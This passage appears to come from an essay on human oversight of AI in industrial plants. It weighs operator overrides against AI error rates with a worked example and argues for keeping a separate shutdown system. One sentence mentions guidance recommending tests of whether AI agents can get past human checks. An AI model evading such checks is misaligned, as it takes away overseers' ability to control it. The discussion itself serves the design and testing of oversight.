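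Critics can reply that a plant may perform worse with human control than without it. Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous error in one decision in 100,000, and operators who can override it catch 60 percent of those errors, leaving 0.4 per 100,000 decisions. The operators also override 1 percent of decisions unnecessarily, and one in 1,000 of those overrides is itself dangerous, which adds one error per 100,000 decisions. The total is 1.4, which is 40 percent more than without the override. If the operators halved their unnecessary overrides, the total would be 0.9 and the override would be worth having.

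The critics' best evidence comes from mining, where lives are at risk and the companies' own records suggest that driverless trucks are safer than manned ones. People also did worse than the automated method in the Claude Code trial and, on average, in the first car-parts experiment. Those results matter less here because the testers had nothing at risk and a shop can reverse most stocking decisions. None of these comparisons involved replacing a safety instrumented system with a learned one.

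A firm can take both arguments seriously by applying the standard in the Western Australian code, which is safety at least as good as a manned operation would provide. It can test both its AI and its reviewers against that standard. For example, it could add harmless imitations of dangerous requests to the queue and count how many the reviewers refuse. The May guidance recommends a similar measure, regular tests of whether agents can get past human checks.

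Comparing the operators' error record with the AI's works for errors common enough to count. Neither can have a useful record for a failure expected once in 10,000 years, and the case for a separate shutdown system doesn't depend on which of them is better.
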